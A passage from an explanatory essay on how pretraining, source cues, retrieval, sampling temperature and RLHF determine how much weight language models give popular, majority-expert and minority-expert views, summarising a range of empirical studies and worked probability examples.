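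These studies are evidence against the idea that training blends conflicting views together, but they don't show how much weight a model gives each side in its default answer. American party politics is also an easy case, because each side has a well-known label and a huge amount of text. A model may have no comparable direction for a minority school in economics or physics with a few dozen papers.

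### How closely real models match the ideal

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether base models give sensible probabilities to meanings as well as to individual tokens. They sampled many answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and grouped answers that meant the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" would. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right about 70% of the time.

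Base models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this results from training with cross-entropy loss. If a model gave its most probable answers 70% confidence but they were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy correction, provided that the model can estimate its chance of giving each answer before it starts to write. Models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, as the theory predicts, because a model can't easily predict its final answer before it has worked through the reasoning. Calibration was also poor after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

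This is indirect evidence that base models come fairly close to the ideal mixture. The test compares confidence with correctness, averaged over many questions that each have one right answer, rather than comparing the model's answers on one disputed question with the share of documents supporting each answer. Errors on individual questions could also cancel out in the average.

The way most models compute probabilities also limits the distributions they can produce. They give each token $x$ a score $h\cdot w_x$, where $h$ is a vector for the context and $w_x$ a vector for the token, and make its probability proportional to $e^{h\cdot w_x}$. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if these vectors have too few dimensions for the complexity of the language, the probabilities must be wrong in at least one context, whatever values the model learns. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates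 the result, so the limit still concerns designers of new models.

An example in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) shows how this can happen. The vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, with king + woman = queen + man. If the relation is exact, so is the corresponding one between probabilities:

$$p_{\text{king}}\,p_{\text{woman}}=p_{\text{queen}}\,p_{\text{man}}$$

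Suppose half the texts continue with "king" and the other half with "woman". A model that gives those two words equal probability must give "queen" and "man" at least as much probability in total, although no text continues with either. This is a bit like blending, since the model produces answers that none of the texts gave. It probably matters little for expert disputes, because positions usually differ over whole sentences, which gives the model many tokens in which to separate them.

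### Whether training favours the correct answer

A model that only matched frequencies would give a true and a false answer equal probability if they appeared in equal numbers of documents. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with both a correct worked solution and a false one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other they were coherent, meaning that the false solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

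The usual way to score such a model is to compare the correct answer with one false answer and see which is more probable. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer wins every comparison, although the model gives correct and false answers the same total probability. The fairer measure adds up all the errors:

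$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

| Parameters | Random errors, share of the correct answer | Random errors, pairwise wins for the correct answer | Coherent errors, share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
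| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability. That is 9 points above the neutral value, whereas the pairwise test suggests an advantage of 37 points. The smaller models showed no advantage on the fairer measure. Very small models also assign probability to answers they have never seen, so their low scores do not mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no false answers, the smallest scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%. A second corpus, in which the correct and false solutions belonged to different problems, gave almost the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%) and showed an advantage for correct answers from 12 million upwards.

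The correct answer had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. The scores are slightly below 50% because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among answers of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. One exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first product in a calculation and left the later steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model favored the correct answer, scoring 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

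A similar test on Wikipedia text gave the same result for consistent errors. When every name in half the paragraphs was replaced according to one fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan", models rated the true paragraph as more probable in 46 to 49% of pairs. Pairwise scoring is acceptable here because each paragraph has only one false version.

Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours truth because a correct rule takes less space to store than a collection of unrelated errors. Two experiments meant to confirm this did not. In one, increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised the correct answer's pairwise win rate from 47% to 79% but left its share of the probability almost unchanged (47.9% before, 47.8% after). In the other, the correct answer's share did not rise as the false rule required more stored constants. In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws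 the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system and presents the "compression" in the title as an interpretation rather than a measured cause.

The share did change when a model could predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer got 54 to 57% against random errors, but 43 to 45% when one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the error that the digit selected. Krestnikov also can't tell whether these models shifted towards the false answers or just became less confident in the right one.

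Frequency also mattered. When coherent false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest model gave them the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it did so in 90%. A model that reproduced a 60/40 split perfectly would rate the more common answer higher in every pair, so these results don't show that training exaggerates a majority. Random errors had less influence than coherent ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 31.4% among answers of equal length, compared with the 20% that frequency alone predicts.

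One researcher did all of this work, using problems with provable answers and models far smaller than commercial ones. The largest models were trained only twice per condition, and a 413-million-parameter model of an older design showed hardly any advantage for the correct answer. The paper makes no claims about production systems.

Still, the results give some reason to doubt that pretraining by itself removes a consistent system of claims, true or false. Most serious expert positions are consistent systems, and so are some popular errors. If the 120 A documents all repeat one consistent myth, nothing here suggests that training will reduce its 29.3%. If they instead give 60 different wrong figures, two documents each, then each wrong figure has about 0.5%, well below C's 12.2%. C would then rank well among single answers just because the A documents contradict each other. Any further advantage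 would need another source, perhaps a learned preference for certain kinds of document.

### Positions too rare to learn

The derivation of the mixture also assumes that the model has enough capacity to store every position. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the 410 documents on this question would be about one document in nine million. Getting C's share right would reduce the average cross-entropy only very slightly, and a model of limited size may reduce it more by using that capacity for something else.

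In an early study of how models learn rare facts, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a simple factual question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

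To test whether the link was causal, Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The document counts are rough, since only a third of 300 manually checked documents contained enough information to answer the question. The researchers also estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, a forecast that now looks wrong.

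A model's recall of facts can jump suddenly, rather than improve gradually, as their share of the training data grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their proportion. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the details when biographies made up 40%. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

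Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack of fixed size. Each fact takes up room, and its value depends on how often it comes up in training. As long as general web text offers a better return on the remaining room, the model learns almost none of the biographies. Once the biographies offer the better return, it learns most of them. The theory predicts that the frequency a fact needs, $f_{\text{thres}}$, falls as model size $M$ grows:

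$$f_{\text{thres}}\sim\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models get larger. The predicted exponent $\alpha+1$ was 1.28, and an experiment gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Discarding data can therefore increase what a model learns. When the researchers kept only half the biographies, so that each came up twice as often, accuracy rose from almost zero to 37%. Restating facts in a very compact form also helped. By this logic, a model might learn a minority school's views better from a few central claims that many documents repeat than from a large literature in which every paper says something different.

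But birth dates and employers are arbitrary, so a model has to store each one separately. An expert argument reuses its field's vocabulary and background, which the model learns anyway, so it probably takes less additional capacity to store. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes with real, varied text, though they think thresholds still apply to individual pieces of knowledge.

For the largest recent models, recalling facts is often a bigger obstacle than storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. They then tested recall with separate questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to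 recall 25 to 33% of them when answering without a reasoning step.

These models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. C could also be stored but hard to recall, so a large model might continue one of C's papers accurately and still omit C when answering a plain question. This comparison may overstate how well models store C, because Calderon and colleagues tested facts that have an encyclopaedia article and an undisputed answer. A position that appears only in 50 specialist papers could be missing from the model altogether.

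## Whether models weigh sources by their reliability

The claim that a thousand casual mentions outweigh one rigorous analysis assumes that every document counts the same. A model that only matched frequencies would give the analysis's conclusion a probability of 1 in 1,001. A prompt worded like a rigorous analysis would raise that probability, but only because the model would then be predicting how that kind of text continues.

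For a model to weigh sources by reliability, a claim from a careful source would have to influence its answers more than the same claim from a careless source, however the answers are worded. This could happen during training, as the model learns from documents one after another, or later, when a user or a search tool puts several documents into the prompt. A model may well weigh sources in one of these settings and not the other.

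### Style as a cue in training

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early test of the first possibility, used 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Five texts in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all of these texts, then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability. A score of 50% would mean style made no difference.

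Facts from newspaper-style texts beat facts from novel-style texts in 63.9% of pairs and facts from social media posts in 60.7%. For facts from scientific reports, the figures were 61.8% and 59.1%, and there was no real difference between newspapers and scientific reports. Facts from text with correct spelling beat facts from text with errors in 59.5% of pairs.

Frequency can't explain these results, because each version had five texts. Similarity between the training texts and the test sentences can't explain them either. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper facts over the novel facts in 64.8% of pairs. It had transferred information from one kind of text to another, and more of it from the formal text.

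The effect is modest, though, and varies a lot. In the comparison of newspapers with novels, the score was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. The scores measure how often a model prefers a version, not how strongly, so we can't use them to work out how many casual mentions one newspaper article would offset. None of the style comparisons used unequal numbers of texts. Larger models may have a stronger preference. Among the Pythia models it grew with size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of pairs.

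### Agreement with other text

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour features found in texts that tend to agree with the rest of the training data. Newspaper style, for example, would get extra weight because other documents usually support what newspapers report.

The experiment used two groups of invented newspapers and named one newspaper at the start of each biography. For some people, extra texts in a neutral style supported the first group's version more often than the second's. For other people, each group had one text and no extra texts supported either version. When the extra texts were evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the two versions for the second set of people. As the split moved towards 9 to 1, the model increasingly favoured the group that the extra texts had supported more often. The same thing happened when the only cue to a newspaper's group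 was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model wasn't just memorising names.

Li and colleagues also removed the preference for newspaper style by training with equal support for newspapers and novels, and reversed it with 9 to 1 support for novels. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't show that agreement produced the original preference. They acknowledge that they ran no such experiment in pretraining, and that results from synthetic biographies may not apply to real data.

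If the hypothesis is right, a model learns less from a source that often contradicts other text, even when the source is correct. During pretraining, a model can't check claims against the world, so agreement with other text is its only evidence of a source's reliability. Suppose that the supporters of C, the minority expert view in the invented case, publish in a small journal of their own, and that other documents discuss ten of the journal's claims and contradict nine of them. Even if C's supporters are right about all nine, the journal's name becomes a sign of text that conflicts with other documents, and the model learns less from the journal's next article, even on a subject that nobody else has written about.

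If the same authors published in a general journal, they would benefit from its other articles, most of which agree with the rest of the corpus. The penalty should therefore be heaviest for a school of thought with its own journals and vocabulary, while a lone dissenter in a mainstream journal may avoid most of it.

### Source labels in training

A web address or a publication's name could give a model a more direct cue than style. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with labels that had no prior meaning in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement started with one of two random strings. Separate training examples contained questions and answers about names such as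 "xyz". Statements that started with the first string were always consistent with those answers, while statements that started with the second never were.

In a second stage, the model learned new names from statements with either string, this time without questions and answers. It later answered questions about a new name better if the statement contained the string that was reliable in the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the strings differently. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

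The differences were small and were clear only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also couldn't explain why, when they asked directly who a new name referred to, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which models rely more on a source that has been accurate.

In a further experiment, the labels were imperfect. Text marked with the first string was right 95% of the time, and text marked with the second was wrong 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false statements from the good source more than true statements from the bad one. In the invented case, C would be at the same disadvantage if its supporters published somewhere with a poor record. The paper also warns that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain weight in this way, because so much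 other text seems to support them. The documents for A, the popular view, could reinforce each other if they all repeated the same myth.

Labels can also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on useful facts mixed with seven times as much junk text. Without junk, a model stored about one bit of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. With junk and the same number of exposures, it stored a twentieth as much. Putting the same special token before every useful text raised this to half the junk-free amount, although the model was never told what the token meant.

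This is encouraging for careful writing in a corpus full of chatter, but it doesn't test how models handle conflicting sources, because the junk did not contradict the useful facts. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, text counted as useful in this experiment because its subjects came up often, not because it agreed with other text. Repetition also provided much of the label's benefit. With 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without a label, but that doesn't help a position that appears in few documents.

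According to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), most pretraining text has no such labels, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial differences in style. Ahdritz and Kleiman see promise in metadata conditioning, which means training a model with information such as each document's web address. Existing models of this kind are small proofs of concept. The position of the label probably matters too. In the experiment with invented newspapers, the model's internal representations separated the two groups when the newspaper's name came first, but not when it came last. A model has already made its predictions about the text by the time it reaches a name at the end, so a list of references may be much less useful than an address at the top.

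### Conflicting documents in the prompt

With retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked, the conflicting claims are side by side in the prompt, and the model can compare them without any change to its parameters. Which documents are fetched still matters. If a search tool drew ten of the invented case's 410 documents at random, it would miss C about 27% of the time. Real search tools rank documents instead of drawing them at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

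Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between such documents. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose one of the two answers. The researchers ran each question with and without source names and measured the change in the probability of an answer:

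$$SP=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{tables with sources})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{tables without sources})$$

This removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also presented the tables in both orders, because models often favour a particular position.

Models gave a higher probability to an answer from a table with a named source of any kind than to one from a table with no source. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, but an academic title helped only a little. Models may therefore put less weight on C if its supporters are professors writing under their own names and a government agency has endorsed B, the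 majority expert view.

Repetition was enough to reverse this ranking. In one test, a government table gave one answer, and two identical tables from different social media users gave the other. All 13 models now favoured the social media answer, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. Other versions of the test suggest that the second copy of the text mattered far more than the second source. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was about 30 points. When a single table named both users as its source, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's answer.

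Within a prompt, two copies of a casual mention may be enough to outweigh an official source. A model could give more weight to a press release that a search tool returns twice than to one review article reporting that many researchers agree, although Schuster and colleagues did not test this. Removing identical documents from the search results would help, but it would miss lightly rewritten copies, which also survive duplicate removal in training corpora.

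Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. It worked better to fine-tune the model, which the researchers did by training Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted. The model still preferred government sources, even though its training examples had included only newspapers and individuals.

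These models had to answer without reasoning first, and the documents were bare tables with equally plausible facts. Adding a third option, "Can't be answered", made little difference. When the tables named their sources, nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 13%, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

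Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models more realistic documents. They used GPT-4o to write texts about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site, along with conspiratorial texts from an unknown source. Each text had a matching source label, and the prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of failure rates across sources.

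| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer from a single untrustworthy document | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Follow the better of two conflicting documents | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Leave the worse document's claims out of a summary | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

The models did best when they had a better document to compare. When they had only a bad one, GPT-4o and o3 almost always repeated its answer. All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked, but they often failed to act on this. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning identified a fan fiction story as not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story. Models that reason before answering generally did better, especially at resolving contradictions, while larger models in the same family often did no better than smaller ones. Developers have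 since released much stronger models, so these failure rates are probably out of date.

Differences in writing style also seem to have helped the models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable outlet, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the articles in each real pair were harder to tell apart because the writing was more similar. Most of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers, which it gave in about 22% of cases. It gave one of these after saying that a Reuters article was the more trustworthy of two that disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt.

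Both experiments reward models that rank sources by publisher. In the SMeL Test, the encyclopaedia or newspaper is right by design, so a model that always deferred to it would get a perfect score on contradictions. A model following the same rule would reject C whenever C's supporters could publish only on their own websites, however good their data.

### Whether the answer admits the conflict

A model could report that its documents disagree instead of choosing one side. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do this. They took 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked models to write a three-paragraph report on each from web pages with opposing answers. Another model then split each report into separate claims and compared every claim with every page. A claim counts as conflicted if at least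 one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. A claim that includes the exception, such as "vaccination is recommended for most people, but not for those with certain allergies", can avoid being counted as conflicted because both kinds of page support part of it.

About half the claims were conflicted (51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out disagreements barely changed these figures, to 50%, 51% and 56% respectively.

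These numbers probably overstate the problem. If a report says that one source claims X and another claims Y, the method can split the sentence into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the sentence reports the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the more detailed instructions didn't work better, and they describe the results as suggestive rather than conclusive.

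The measure also treats every document as equally reliable. If a model answers from eight documents, six supporting B, one supporting C and one supporting A, the measure counts a plain statement of B as conflicted. It would still do so if the single page for A were the only one that disagreed. A model trained to lower its score could therefore learn false balance, hedging as readily in response to popular errors as to serious dissent.

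Pointing out conflicts to a model can improve its answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with documents from a web search. Among the questions where they detected a conflict, a second attempt corrected 37 to 74% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. In one such case, the model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

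A summary can also lose a minority view without misreporting any facts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from members of the US public, 1,000 on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Models summarised each full set, and a smaller model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans'. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

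People can be wrong when they call their own views unusual, and some of these people had simply written that they were unsure. But when the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were similar, at 0.03 and 0.04, compared with only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Retrieval can't explain these gaps, because the models were given every opinion.

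The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. Some gap is also reasonable in a short text, since a summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would cover rare views in less detail. The study covers public opinion and does not distinguish rare views backed by strong evidence from those with none.

### What kind of authority counts

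Style, institution and agreement with other text all affect how much weight a model gives a claim, and repeating a claim in a prompt can outweigh its source's standing. None of the experiments behind these findings varied the quality of the evidence. They used conflicting claims about invented birth dates, budgets and shirt colours, with no data or argument on either side. A direct test would give a model two disagreeing papers in the same style and from the same journal, one reporting a large randomised trial and the other a few anecdotes. It would then swap their conclusions and repeat the comparison.

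In the invented case, cues such as style act much like counting journals twice in the corpus. If they favour B and C documents equally, both expert views gain on A, the popular view, but B keeps 4.8 times the weight of C. If only B has the institutional backing to earn the extra weight, C's share falls.

The same problem affects any attempt to infer a model's good judgement from whom it agrees with. Closer agreement with Nobel laureates, for example, could come from the quality of their arguments or from how often other people repeat them. This evidence doesn't show that a thousand casual mentions must outweigh one rigorous study, since a model can learn to give some kinds of text more weight than others. But the measured preferences for better sources are mostly modest, and no experiment has shown one rigorous study outweighing anywhere near that many casual mentions.

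## How post-training and sampling narrow many positions to one answer

In the invented case, an ideal base model pretrained on the filtered corpus would give A (the popular view) in 29.3% of its answers, B (the majority expert view) in 58.5%, and C (the minority expert view) in 12.2%. Almost everyone instead uses assistants that have gone through post-training, and the software that runs them may draw tokens at a temperature below 1. Either step can sharpen the mixture, which means moving probability from less likely answers to the most likely or best-rewarded one.

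### Lowering the temperature

At a temperature of $T$, the software draws token $x$ with probability

$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2. Squaring the document counts of 120, 240 and 50 gives 14,400, 57,600 and 2,500, so C falls from 12.2% of answers to 3.4%.

| Temperature | A, popular view | B, majority expert view | C, minority expert view |
|---|---|---|---|
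| 2 | 32.7% | 46.2% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 29.3% | 58.5% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 77.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 94.0% | 0.2% |

B starts out 4.8 times as likely as C. At $T=0.5$ it is $4.8^2$, or about 23, times as likely. At a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so C never appears. This is how a position found in 59% of the text can end up in nearly all of the answers.

The table treats each position as a single token. In a real answer the software applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the result also depends on how people word each position. Suppose A and C each have a stock phrase, but B's 240 documents open in ten different ways, with 24 documents each. At $T=0.5$ the shares are then 64% for A, 25% for B and 11% for C, and at a temperature of 0 the model always gives A. B keeps its lead if its ten wordings share their first few words and diverge later.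 Low temperature favours the most common wording even when that wording doesn't express the most common view, so a slogan may gain at the expense of a position that many people have argued for in their own words.

### Rewarding some answers more than others

Temperature can't change the order in which a model ranks the next tokens, but training on rewards can. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that only pursues reward can drift into strange text. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $r(y)$ its reward, training tries to maximise

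$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not moved at all, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of movement costs. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite $J(\pi)$ as $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, by the same inequality that showed why the best prediction is a mixture, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

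Suppose the reward model scores B 0.2 higher than A or C, and $\beta$ is 0.1. B's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the shares become 6.2% for A, 91.3% for B and 2.6% for C. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would leave C with 0.4%. Sampling at a low temperature compounds the sharpening from the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $T=0.5$, C appears in about one answer in 1,260.

A is still 2.4 times as likely as C, as it was before the training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. Reward training therefore need not harm a minority view. If graders could give B and C the same high mark and A a mark one point lower, A would almost vanish and C would rise to 17.2%, its share of the expert documents that support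 B or C. C would draw level with B if its reward were $0.1\times\ln 4.8$, or about 0.16, higher than B's, and would overtake B with any larger advantage. With a reward 0.2 higher than both of the other views, C would get about 51% of the answers.

Whether the optimum counts as mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers, depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that no answer with a nonzero starting probability falls to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the remaining probability can still be negligible. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded of two answers with equal starting probability more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Both results follow from the same formula,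 but only the second matters much for what users see. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time.

Real training can narrow a model further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up printing only one number. That number was 1 in most runs, so it was apparently 2 in some. The model was already more likely to print 1 before training, and under the formula, equal rewards can't make 2 the more likely answer, so chance during training probably played a part. The same thing could happen to B and C even if graders scored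 them equally.

### Why raters may favour the majority view

B might earn its extra 0.2 because it has better evidence behind it, and then the raters are doing their job. But raters could also favour B because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it with psychological research in which people like familiar text more and find easily read text more truthful. They model the reward as

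$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for noise.) A base model's probabilities stand in for familiarity. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the positions are equally useful, the familiarity bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and the invented shares change exactly as they do at $T=0.5$. The bias alone would cut C's share by almost three quarters, even though no rater objected to C.

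Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

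This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that they prefer typical opinions. A base model also gives higher probability to clear, well-formed prose, which is more helpful, so part of the measured $\alpha$ may reflect quality. An essay could also defend C in conventional prose. But if familiar claims also seem more correct, matching the pairs on correctness would hide some of the bias. Combining 0.57 with a developer's $\beta$ would not give the exponent, because the estimate uses likelihoods per token and one dataset's rating scale. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias.

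Raters also disagree with one another, and a reward model has to turn their disagreement into scores. The standard approach, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the proportion of raters who prefer B to C is

$$P(B\succ C)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

Suppose the raters are experts who split 75/25 between B and C, as their field does. B's reward is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than C's. With $\beta$ at 1, training triples the model's existing 4.8-to-one ratio of B to C, making B 14.4 times as likely. C then gets 6.5% of the answers that state either view, although a quarter of the raters preferred it. Training has in effect counted the majority twice, once in the documents and once in the ratings. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is instead multiplied by $3^{10}$, and C appears in about one in 283,000 of these answers.

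Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe this double counting and call its extreme form preference collapse. They stress that it occurs even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. In their simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and a model that maximises reward gives the first answer every time. Disagreement on this scale is realistic. The paper cites rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects. It also shows that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same general kind does not remove the bias.

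In their experiments with two older models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model was much more evenly divided. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, because each added token lowers a text's probability. That makes the experiments less relevant to positions. The probability of C is the total probability of all the texts that state it, which can be substantial even if each text is very improbable. The experiments therefore don't show that a view held by a minority of raters disappears.

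### Which stage of training narrows the answers

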